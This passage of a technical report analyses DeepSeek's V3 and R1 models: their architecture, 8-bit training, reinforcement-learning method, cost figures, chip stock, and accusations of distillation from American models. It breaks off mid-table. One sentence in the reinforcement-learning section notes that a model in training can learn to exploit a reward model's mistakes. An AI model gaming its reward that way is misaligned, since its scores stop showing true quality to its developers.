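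Before post-training, V3 beat Llama 3.1-405B on most benchmarks, scoring 64.4% against 52.8% on MMLU-Pro and 61.6% against 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But this is not a controlled comparison. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which might explain much of V3's lead, and Llama was slightly better at plain text prediction (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548, where lower is better). The experiments by Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, which found a roughly sevenfold saving, are better evidence for the method.

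Mixture of experts works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead adds an adjustable number, or bias, to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

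Suppose experts A and B score 0.62 and 0.61 for the last of a token's eight places. A would normally get the token. But if A received too many tokens in each of the last 20 steps, its bias has fallen by 0.02, so B gets the token instead. The bias affects only this choice, and the weight given to B's output still depends on B's original score.

In the larger test model, replacing the penalty with the bias lowered prediction error from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. A further experiment suggests that the improvement comes from letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, rather than from the bias itself. In models with a billion parameters, the usual penalty, which discourages imbalance within each text, gave a loss of 2.258. The bias gave 2.253, as did a penalty applied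 only to imbalance across a whole batch of texts.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes a new token, its attention step compares that token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. V3 has 128 attention heads working in parallel, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Standard attention of this size would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, and the chip would have to reread all the stored numbers for each new token.

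DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in V2, the model before V3, to shrink this store. The layer first compresses its representation of the token, *h*, into a much shorter list, *c*. It can then derive the keys *k* and values *v* from *c*:

*c* = *W*_down × *h*

*k* = *W*_K × *c*

*v* = *W*_V × *c*

Each *W* is a grid of numbers that the model learns in training. The chip stores only *c*, which has 512 numbers in V3, while *h* has 7,168.

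Rebuilding every key for every new token would waste the saving, but a rearrangement makes this unnecessary. A head measures relevance by multiplying the new token's query, *q* = *W*_Q × *h*_new, by the earlier token's key:

*q*ᵀ*k* = (*W*_Q *h*_new)ᵀ(*W*_K *c*) = *h*_newᵀ (*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K) *c*

The product in the last bracket is the same for all tokens, so the software can calculate it once and apply it directly to *c*. (V3 also compresses the queries, which this simplified version leaves out.)

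Rotary embeddings, the usual way of representing word order, would interfere with this method. They insert a rotation between *W*_Q and *W*_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the product would no longer be constant. DeepSeek therefore put the position information in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer, while standard attention would store about 57 times as many. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives the formula for V2, which equals the storage standard attention would need for 2.25 heads.

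Most rival models had already replaced standard attention with a method in which groups of heads share keys and values, so V3's memory saving over them is smaller, but still large. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 516 for Llama 3.1-405B. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek allowed R1 in its benchmark tests, V3's design needs 2.3 gigabytes and Llama's needs 17. V3's attention method was therefore very helpful for a reasoning model like R1, which produces long answers, even though it does little to speed up pre-training.

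Latent attention's memory savings follow directly from its design, but its effect on quality is harder to explain. DeepSeek reported that it outperformed standard attention in V2. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because compression should lose information. They suspect the separate position key caused the improvement, but DeepSeek published no ablation of that key.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

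Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can in theory do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, and 8-bit numbers take half as much memory and link bandwidth. But an 8-bit format has at most 256 distinct values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run.

Software normally reduces these errors by rescaling a whole grid of numbers so that the largest one just fits the format. A single extreme value can then push many small values down to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 numbers passing through the network and for every 128 × 128 block of parameters, so an extreme value could distort only the numbers that shared its scale.

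The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which produced errors of up to nearly 2% in a test that added 4,096 products at a time. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. It also kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

This method has the most convincing ablation of any in V3. Liu and colleagues trained both test models in 8-bit and 16-bit, the smaller on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger on about 0.9 trillion. For each model, the 8-bit and 16-bit losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, which they consider normal random variation. At least some of the numbers needed the fine scaling. Training of the smaller model broke down when the team used 128 × 128 blocks for the signals that carry corrections back through the network.

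### Predicting two tokens at once

During training, V3 had to predict the next token and also the one after that, using an extra module with a single layer:

training loss = loss on the next token + λ × loss on the following token

The weight λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. The idea is to get more learning out of each piece of text. Liu and colleagues took it from earlier work by Gloeckle and others.

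In the larger test model, the extra prediction raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.3% to 74.0%. MMLU fell from 67.5% to 66.6%, and text prediction barely changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of its gain may be luck. Wang and Kantarcioglu also point out that the ablation doesn't account for the extra training time, although one more layer in a model of V3's size probably adds only a few per cent.

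The benefit for inference is clearer. The module can predict a second token, which the main model checks while producing its next one. These predictions were right 85–90% of the time, which let V3 generate 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Predicting the extra token also sped up R1's training.

### Working around the slow links

DeepSeek's servers held eight H800s each. Chips within a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and servers communicate over a network called InfiniBand. Of the two, only NVLink was slower than on the H100. According to Zhao and colleagues, NVLink carried 200 GB/s in each direction, or about 160 in practice, while InfiniBand carried 50 GB/s per chip, or about 40 in practice.

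Tensor parallelism, a common technique, splits each large multiplication across several chips, which then have to combine their results in every layer. The slower NVLink made this unattractive, so DeepSeek avoided it in training. Instead, DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each chip then had to hold more data, so DeepSeek saved memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

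Spreading the experts over eight servers created heavy traffic between them. A token's eight experts could all be in different servers, so it might have to be sent over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four servers. Its code sends the token once to each of those servers, and NVLink carries it to the right chips from there. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers and returned the results as 16-bit numbers, which cut the remaining traffic by a quarter.

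The four-server limit is an unusually direct example of hardware shaping a model, because it sometimes forces the router to skip a high-scoring expert on a fifth server. Zhao and colleagues say they checked the effect on accuracy but give no figures.

Even with these savings, communication between servers took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, processes two small batches of text at once, making predictions for one while calculating how to adjust the model's parameters from the other. This lets a chip compute for one batch while data for the other is in transit.

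DualPipe also feeds batches through the layers from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite later work showing that feeding from both ends is unnecessary, so the benefit must come from overlapping computation with communication. Hiding all the communication could at most double the training speed. DeepSeek did not publish a measurement of the actual gain.

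The workaround reduced the computing capacity available for training. On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom low-level instructions to keep the number that small. The chips were also idle for about 10% of each training step while the sequence of layers filled with work or emptied.

### V3's training compute

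Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

training compute ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Liu and colleagues report 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Dividing the stage's compute by its chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion. The dollar figure for V3 is chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price.

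Zhao and colleagues measured a slightly higher speed of 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the peak. The simple formula gives a lower figure because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. Their count of 250 billion operations per token includes these comparisons and gives a speed of 386 trillion per second. This is good evidence that the reported chip-hours are about right for a model of this size, assuming DeepSeek was honest about the number of tokens.

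Both percentages overstate how fully DeepSeek used its chips, because V3 did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the theoretical peak is twice as high. The chips ran at less than 20% of that peak. DeepSeek saved compute mainly by needing fewer operations, and less by running its chips close to their limit. At the same speed, a model that needed as many operations per token as Llama 3.1-405B would have taken about 530 days to train on the same amount of text.

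The ablations also used a lot of compute, which is not included in the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One run of the larger test model took 2–3% of V3's training compute, and each comparison needed two runs.

### Teaching V3 to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned only from trial and error on problems with checkable answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules scored them. A mathematics answer earned a point if it matched the known solution, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model also got credit for marking off its reasoning from its final answer.

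The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. Two safeguards limit how much one update can change the model and how far the model can drift from a recent copy of itself.

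If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right, compared with 15% for a model that solves it 1% of the time. These odds support Forethought's view that reasoning training needs a strong base model.

The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. This network, called a value model, is usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek's algorithm drops it, which saves a lot of memory and arithmetic. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a 16-billion-parameter model. Proximal policy optimisation did much worse at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. DeepSeek's algorithm therefore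 seems to be more efficient and easier to use, but not much better at teaching a model to reason.

The rules also replaced the reward model, another neural network that developers often train to judge answers. The model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more compute. DeepSeek used reward models only for R1, and only on requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing.

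R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the improvement came from using more computation at inference.

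The rise is strong evidence that reinforcement learning works on such problems, but R1-Zero did not learn to reason from scratch. It was built on V3, whose training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek did not include them on purpose. V3 may therefore have benefited from some accidental distillation.

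R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages, starting again from V3's base model:

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3's base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Trained the base model on thousands of readable solutions, adapted from R1-Zero's | 59.0% | 50.1% |
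| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, including correct answers sampled during the project | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests. The extra stages greatly improved this score but added only two points on AIME. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1, with 75.8% against 71.5%. R1-Zero already had most of R1's reasoning ability on these tests.

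Reinforcement learning for both models and creating training examples took a total of 147,000 H800 chip-hours, about 6% of the chip-hours used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments on a smaller model, using older A100 chips.

DeepSeek then used distillation within its own family of models, training the released chat version of V3 partly on the outputs of an internal R1 model. In a test on an earlier model, V2.5, this kind of training raised the score on 500 MATH benchmark problems from 74.6% to 83.2% but doubled the length of the answers.

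### R1's results beside o1's

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
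| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage (F1 score) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Each model leads on five of the ten benchmarks. R1 matched o1 most closely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, the kind it was trained on. The largest gap is on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, so reasoning helps less. DeepSeek also focused V3's training more on Chinese knowledge, which probably lowered the score on this English test.

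The o1 figures come from OpenAI, because Guo and colleagues had difficulty using o1 from mainland China. Test conditions may have differed, so gaps of a point or less mean little. R1 also matched o1 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind comparisons. On 24 January 2025 the two shared first place with a Google model, after adjusting for answer style.

Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The AIME problems came out in February 2024, and V3's training text runs to July of that year. Guo and colleagues removed texts that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question, but they concede this does not catch paraphrases. R1's score of 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad is reassuring because that contest took place after the text was collected, though there is no o1 score to compare it with.

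### Which methods answered the H800's weakness

Most of these methods would be attractive to any developer:

| Method | What it mainly saves | Specific to the H800? | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No | Google's GShard |
| Latent attention | Memory | No | Shared keys and values, as in Llama 3.1 |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time and memory | No | Nvidia's Transformer Engine software |
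| Two-token prediction | Inference time | No | Research at Meta |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | NVLink traffic | Yes | Less reason to do so with H100s |
| Four-server limit and DualPipe | InfiniBand traffic and waiting | Partly | Earlier methods for overlapping work |
| Group relative policy optimisation | Memory and arithmetic | No | Simplifies an OpenAI algorithm |

Zhao and colleagues present all the work on communication as a response to the H800. Avoiding tensor parallelism fits that description best. The four-server limit and DualPipe mainly address the limits of InfiniBand, which was no slower for DeepSeek than for other buyers of the same equipment. A company with H100s would also have had good reason to use both techniques, although with faster NVLink it could more easily have used less careful designs.

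V3 drew on American precedents but was not a copy of them. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, for example, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that had used it. DeepSeek also got all the methods to work together in one stable run, which was an achievement.

DeepSeek released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, so American developers could adopt both without repeating the research. Meta moved from the dense design of Llama 3.1 to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, though it may have planned to do so anyway. Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle finely scaled 8-bit numbers in hardware, but Nvidia had announced this before V3 came out. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their models for outsiders to know how much they borrowed from DeepSeek.

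Companies with better hardware may gain more from V3's design than DeepSeek did. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication over InfiniBand limits a model like V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 newer chips at 900 GB/s, the limit would be about 1,200. Chinese companies could not legally buy the GB200. Both figures are theoretical maximums that nobody had tested, but they show how much mixture-of-experts models benefit from fast links.

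## What DeepSeek's cost figures leave out

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure estimates what training V3 would have cost on rented chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates it by multiplying the chip-hours by $2, an assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published an expanded version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
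|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added by R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

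The R1 rows come from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used 512 H800s to train R1-Zero for about 198 hours (roughly 101,000 chip-hours) and R1 for about 80 hours (roughly 41,000 chip-hours).

Some news reports treated $294,000 as the whole cost of R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That comparison makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. But R1 was built on V3's base model, and including V3 raises the total to $5.87 million and lowers the ratio to about 17. Even this ratio compares a narrow estimate for one model with a loose remark about older ones.

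The V3 and R1 figures also overlap, because the released chat version of V3 learned partly from an internal R1 model. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours partly because that internal model had already gone through the compute-intensive training. It is unclear whether the R1 total includes that model's training.

### Experiments, staff and hardware

Liu and colleagues disclose the largest omission from DeepSeek's cost figures, stating that their total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

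Some of those experiments appear in the same paper. The three comparisons on the larger test model, for load balancing, two-token prediction and 8-bit training, needed six runs. At 2–3% of V3's training compute each, these runs would add 12–18%, or $0.6–1 million at the same rental price. This estimate covers only the experiments that DeepSeek published at that size.

The R1 paper likewise gives no cost for the project's early trials, the approaches it abandoned or the preparatory runs on A100s. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which showed no meaningful improvement on AIME problems. They got good results only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. They also abandoned two other approaches. One trained a second model to judge each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through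 possible answers much as DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through moves in Go.

A company that reads the R1 paper can skip the small models and both abandoned approaches. The published total therefore gives a fair idea of what it would cost to repeat DeepSeek's work using the paper's method, but not of what DeepSeek spent developing that method.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much its experiments cost. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. If DeepSeek used three to ten times as much compute on experiments as on the official training of V3 and R1 (both multiples are guesses), the experiments would have cost $18–59 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

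Staff cost a lot too. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 150 employees. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers there earn $100,000–200,000 a year. At those rates, paying 150 people would cost $15–30 million a year, and senior researchers presumably earn more.

| Expense | In DeepSeek's figures? | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Official training of V3 and R1 | Yes | $5.9 million |
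| V3's published large test runs | No | $0.6–1 million |
| All experiments | No | Perhaps $18–59 million |
| One year's pay | No | $15–30 million |
| Renting V3's 2,048 H800s for a full year | Only 57 days of it | $36 million |
| Buying those 2,048 H800s | No | About $55 million |

The last row uses the average price per chip, including servers, implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some costs twice. Developing V3 and R1 probably cost at least tens of millions of dollars, which is cheap by the standards of the leading American companies but more than a start-up with $6 million could afford.

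### DeepSeek's stock of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that finances the company. According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted them. This part of DeepSeek's fleet is well documented. DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 technical paper, and Guo and colleagues mention using A100s to prepare for R1.

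An A100 can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the A100 cluster had a peak speed about 1.5 times that of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. DeepSeek had this cluster for experiments, and the export rules never restricted the cluster's use. V3 is therefore weaker evidence of what a company could have done if the rules had applied from the start.

The size of the newer fleet is much less certain. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis thought the number was about right but the chip was wrong. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100 and both versions made for China:

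- about 10,000 H800s
- about 10,000 H100s
- about 30,000 H20s, including chips on order

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers, including those with A100s, cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. It published no purchase records, so these figures are an informed outsider's estimate. The headline figure of 50,000 Hopper chips also overstates how much training DeepSeek could do, because the H20s would make up three-fifths of those chips but provide only about 18% of their arithmetic speed.

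Critics of the $5.6 million figure often compare it with the $1.6 billion cost of the fleet. That comparison is also unfair, because the fleet served High-Flyer's trading as well as DeepSeek's users, experiments and other models, and it would remain in use for years. In one year, 10,000 H800s provide 87.6 million chip-hours, and V3 and R1 together used 3.4% of that.

The H100s are the part of the estimate that matters most for export controls. American rules barred their sale to China from October 2022, about when Nvidia began shipping them in volume, so a large stock of H100s in China would almost certainly mean someone had broken the rules. Renting them in another country was legal. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published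 its evidence, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in the answer.

V3's final run probably used H800s, as DeepSeek says. The best evidence is the design of the training software, which avoided tensor parallelism and gave up part of each chip's computing capacity to communication. These choices make most sense for a chip with slow links, and a company secretly training on H100s would have had little reason to do the extra work. High-Flyer and DeepSeek could also have bought 2,048 H800s legally until November 2023.

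The match between V3's size and its reported chip-hours supports the number of hours, but it doesn't show which chip DeepSeek used. The H100 and H800 have the same arithmetic speed, so the calculation would give similar results for either. None of this evidence covers the experiments, which DeepSeek could have run on H100s even if it trained V3 on H800s exactly as described.

### R1's compute beside o1's

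Comparing training compute avoids the problem of what each company includes in its costs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10^25, a tenfold difference.

The estimate of R1's training compute is fairly reliable. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The later stages of V3's training and all of R1's added about 10% to the chip-hours, which gives a total of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips did useful work at the same rate. Epoch AI rounds this up.

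Epoch AI calls the o1 estimate a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, its general-purpose model from May 2024, and that the reasoning training took relatively little extra compute. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption. R1's advantage would be about threefold if the true figure were a third of the estimate, and about thirtyfold if it were three times the estimate.

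At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, 4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $65 million. The fairest rough comparison is therefore $6 million against $65 million, excluding research on both sides. That gap is impressive, but far smaller than the one between $294,000 and more than $100 million. OpenAI also had to discover that this kind of training worked, while DeepSeek knew from o1's published results that the goal was reachable.

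### Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3's low cost was about what anyone should have expected. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained for "a few $10M's".

Amodei argued that V3's cost was on trend at best. Training costs for a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost a quarter to a third as much a year later. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. Together, these two factors imply that V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. At $5.6 million, V3 would meet that mark if Sonnet had cost about $45 million.

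The eightfold figure allows a full year for progress, but Amodei describes V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Using that shorter gap lowers the expected saving:

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 7–10 months | Expected saving if V3 is also weaker by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 |
| 4-fold | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–13.6 |

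If "a few" tens of millions means $20–50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. This range overlaps with every row of the last column, so Amodei's claim holds up reasonably well if V3 was weaker by a factor of two. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, DeepSeek beat the threefold and fourfold trends.

DeepSeek's own tests of the two models gave mixed results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 scored much higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MATH-500 (90.2% against 78.3%) and AIME 2024 (39.2% against 16.0%). V3 did worse on graduate-level science (59.1% against 65.0%) and on fixing bugs in real software (42.0% against 50.8%), and the two scored almost the same on MMLU. V3's lead in mathematics is probably due in part to training on examples from R1. The factor of two is therefore a debatable judgement by the head of a rival company, who argued for stricter export controls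 in the same essay.

The comparison with OpenAI is more favorable to DeepSeek. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o. A tenfold reduction in compute over seven months is a rate of about 52-fold a year, far above Anson Ho's guess of tenfold for the whole field and close to Aaron Scher's highest average for catch-up progress. But if GPT-4o took only a third of the compute that Epoch AI assumes, the rate falls to about eightfold a year, which is quite ordinary.

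V3 was probably on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. Even being on trend was an achievement, because it means a company with far fewer chips had kept up with the field's progress in methods. But it is not evidence that DeepSeek had a private advantage large enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### The accusation that DeepSeek trained on American models

If DeepSeek used the outputs of American models, that would be another cost missing from its total. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. The American government made a much broader accusation on 8 September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, and described distillation (training on another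 model's outputs) as the core of their development rather than a supplement to it.

NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The passage on DeepSeek gives neither the amount of data nor its value. It does list twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train "R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so the release dates of those models are an easy check:

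| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | July 2024 or April 2025, depending on which models the agencies mean | One at most |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
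| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

OpenAI never sold models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The names could refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

At least nine of the twelve models could not have contributed to the original R1, because they did not yet exist. Three of them came out after the period the agencies give. The list would better describe DeepSeek's later work, since the company released updated versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025. Some independent evidence supports this. Ho describes an analysis of the words that different models overuse, which could suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini, though Ho is unsure how much weight the analysis deserves.

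The list also lacks o1, the one model from which R1 could have learned to reason as it does. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied good ordinary answers, but they did not produce the long, self-correcting reasoning that made R1 new.

Other accusations bear more on recent models than on R1. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese companies had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude, only about 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

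China denied the September charges the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but added that distillation is a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). These statements do not explain how DeepSeek trained R1.

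### DeepSeek's account of its training data

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. It again acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pre-training.

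This statement covers only the base model. R1 was also trained on about 800,000 further examples. DeepSeek says it sampled roughly 600,000 from its own partly trained reasoning model and partly reused V3's post-training data for the rest. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a further disclosure that DeepSeek obtains licensed datasets from outside suppliers. The $5.6 million excludes the cost of buying such data, and a buyer cannot always tell whether a model generated it.

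When the journal's referees asked, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that this was true, but other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

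DeepSeek also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without another reasoning model to copy. It is weaker evidence about R1, which scored 79.8% on the 2024 problems and started from a far larger model, trained on web text that contained many answers from other models.

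DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody can determine how much its models gained from OpenAI's. Most likely, R1's reasoning came mainly from its own reinforcement learning, while V3 benefited to an unknown extent from OpenAI model outputs on the web, and perhaps from deliberate use of OpenAI's models as well. The case against later DeepSeek models is stronger.

### How much distillation saves

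Buying a model's outputs costs far less than training the model. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. At OpenAI's list prices in early 2025, that much output would have cost about $43,000 from GPT-4o or $260,000 from o1. If DeepSeek did use such data, including the purchase price would raise its $5.6 million figure by less than 5 percent. The figure would still leave out the much larger cost of the American compute used to create the stronger models.

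To measure what a weaker model can gain from R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek distilled it into several of Alibaba's Qwen models by training them on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
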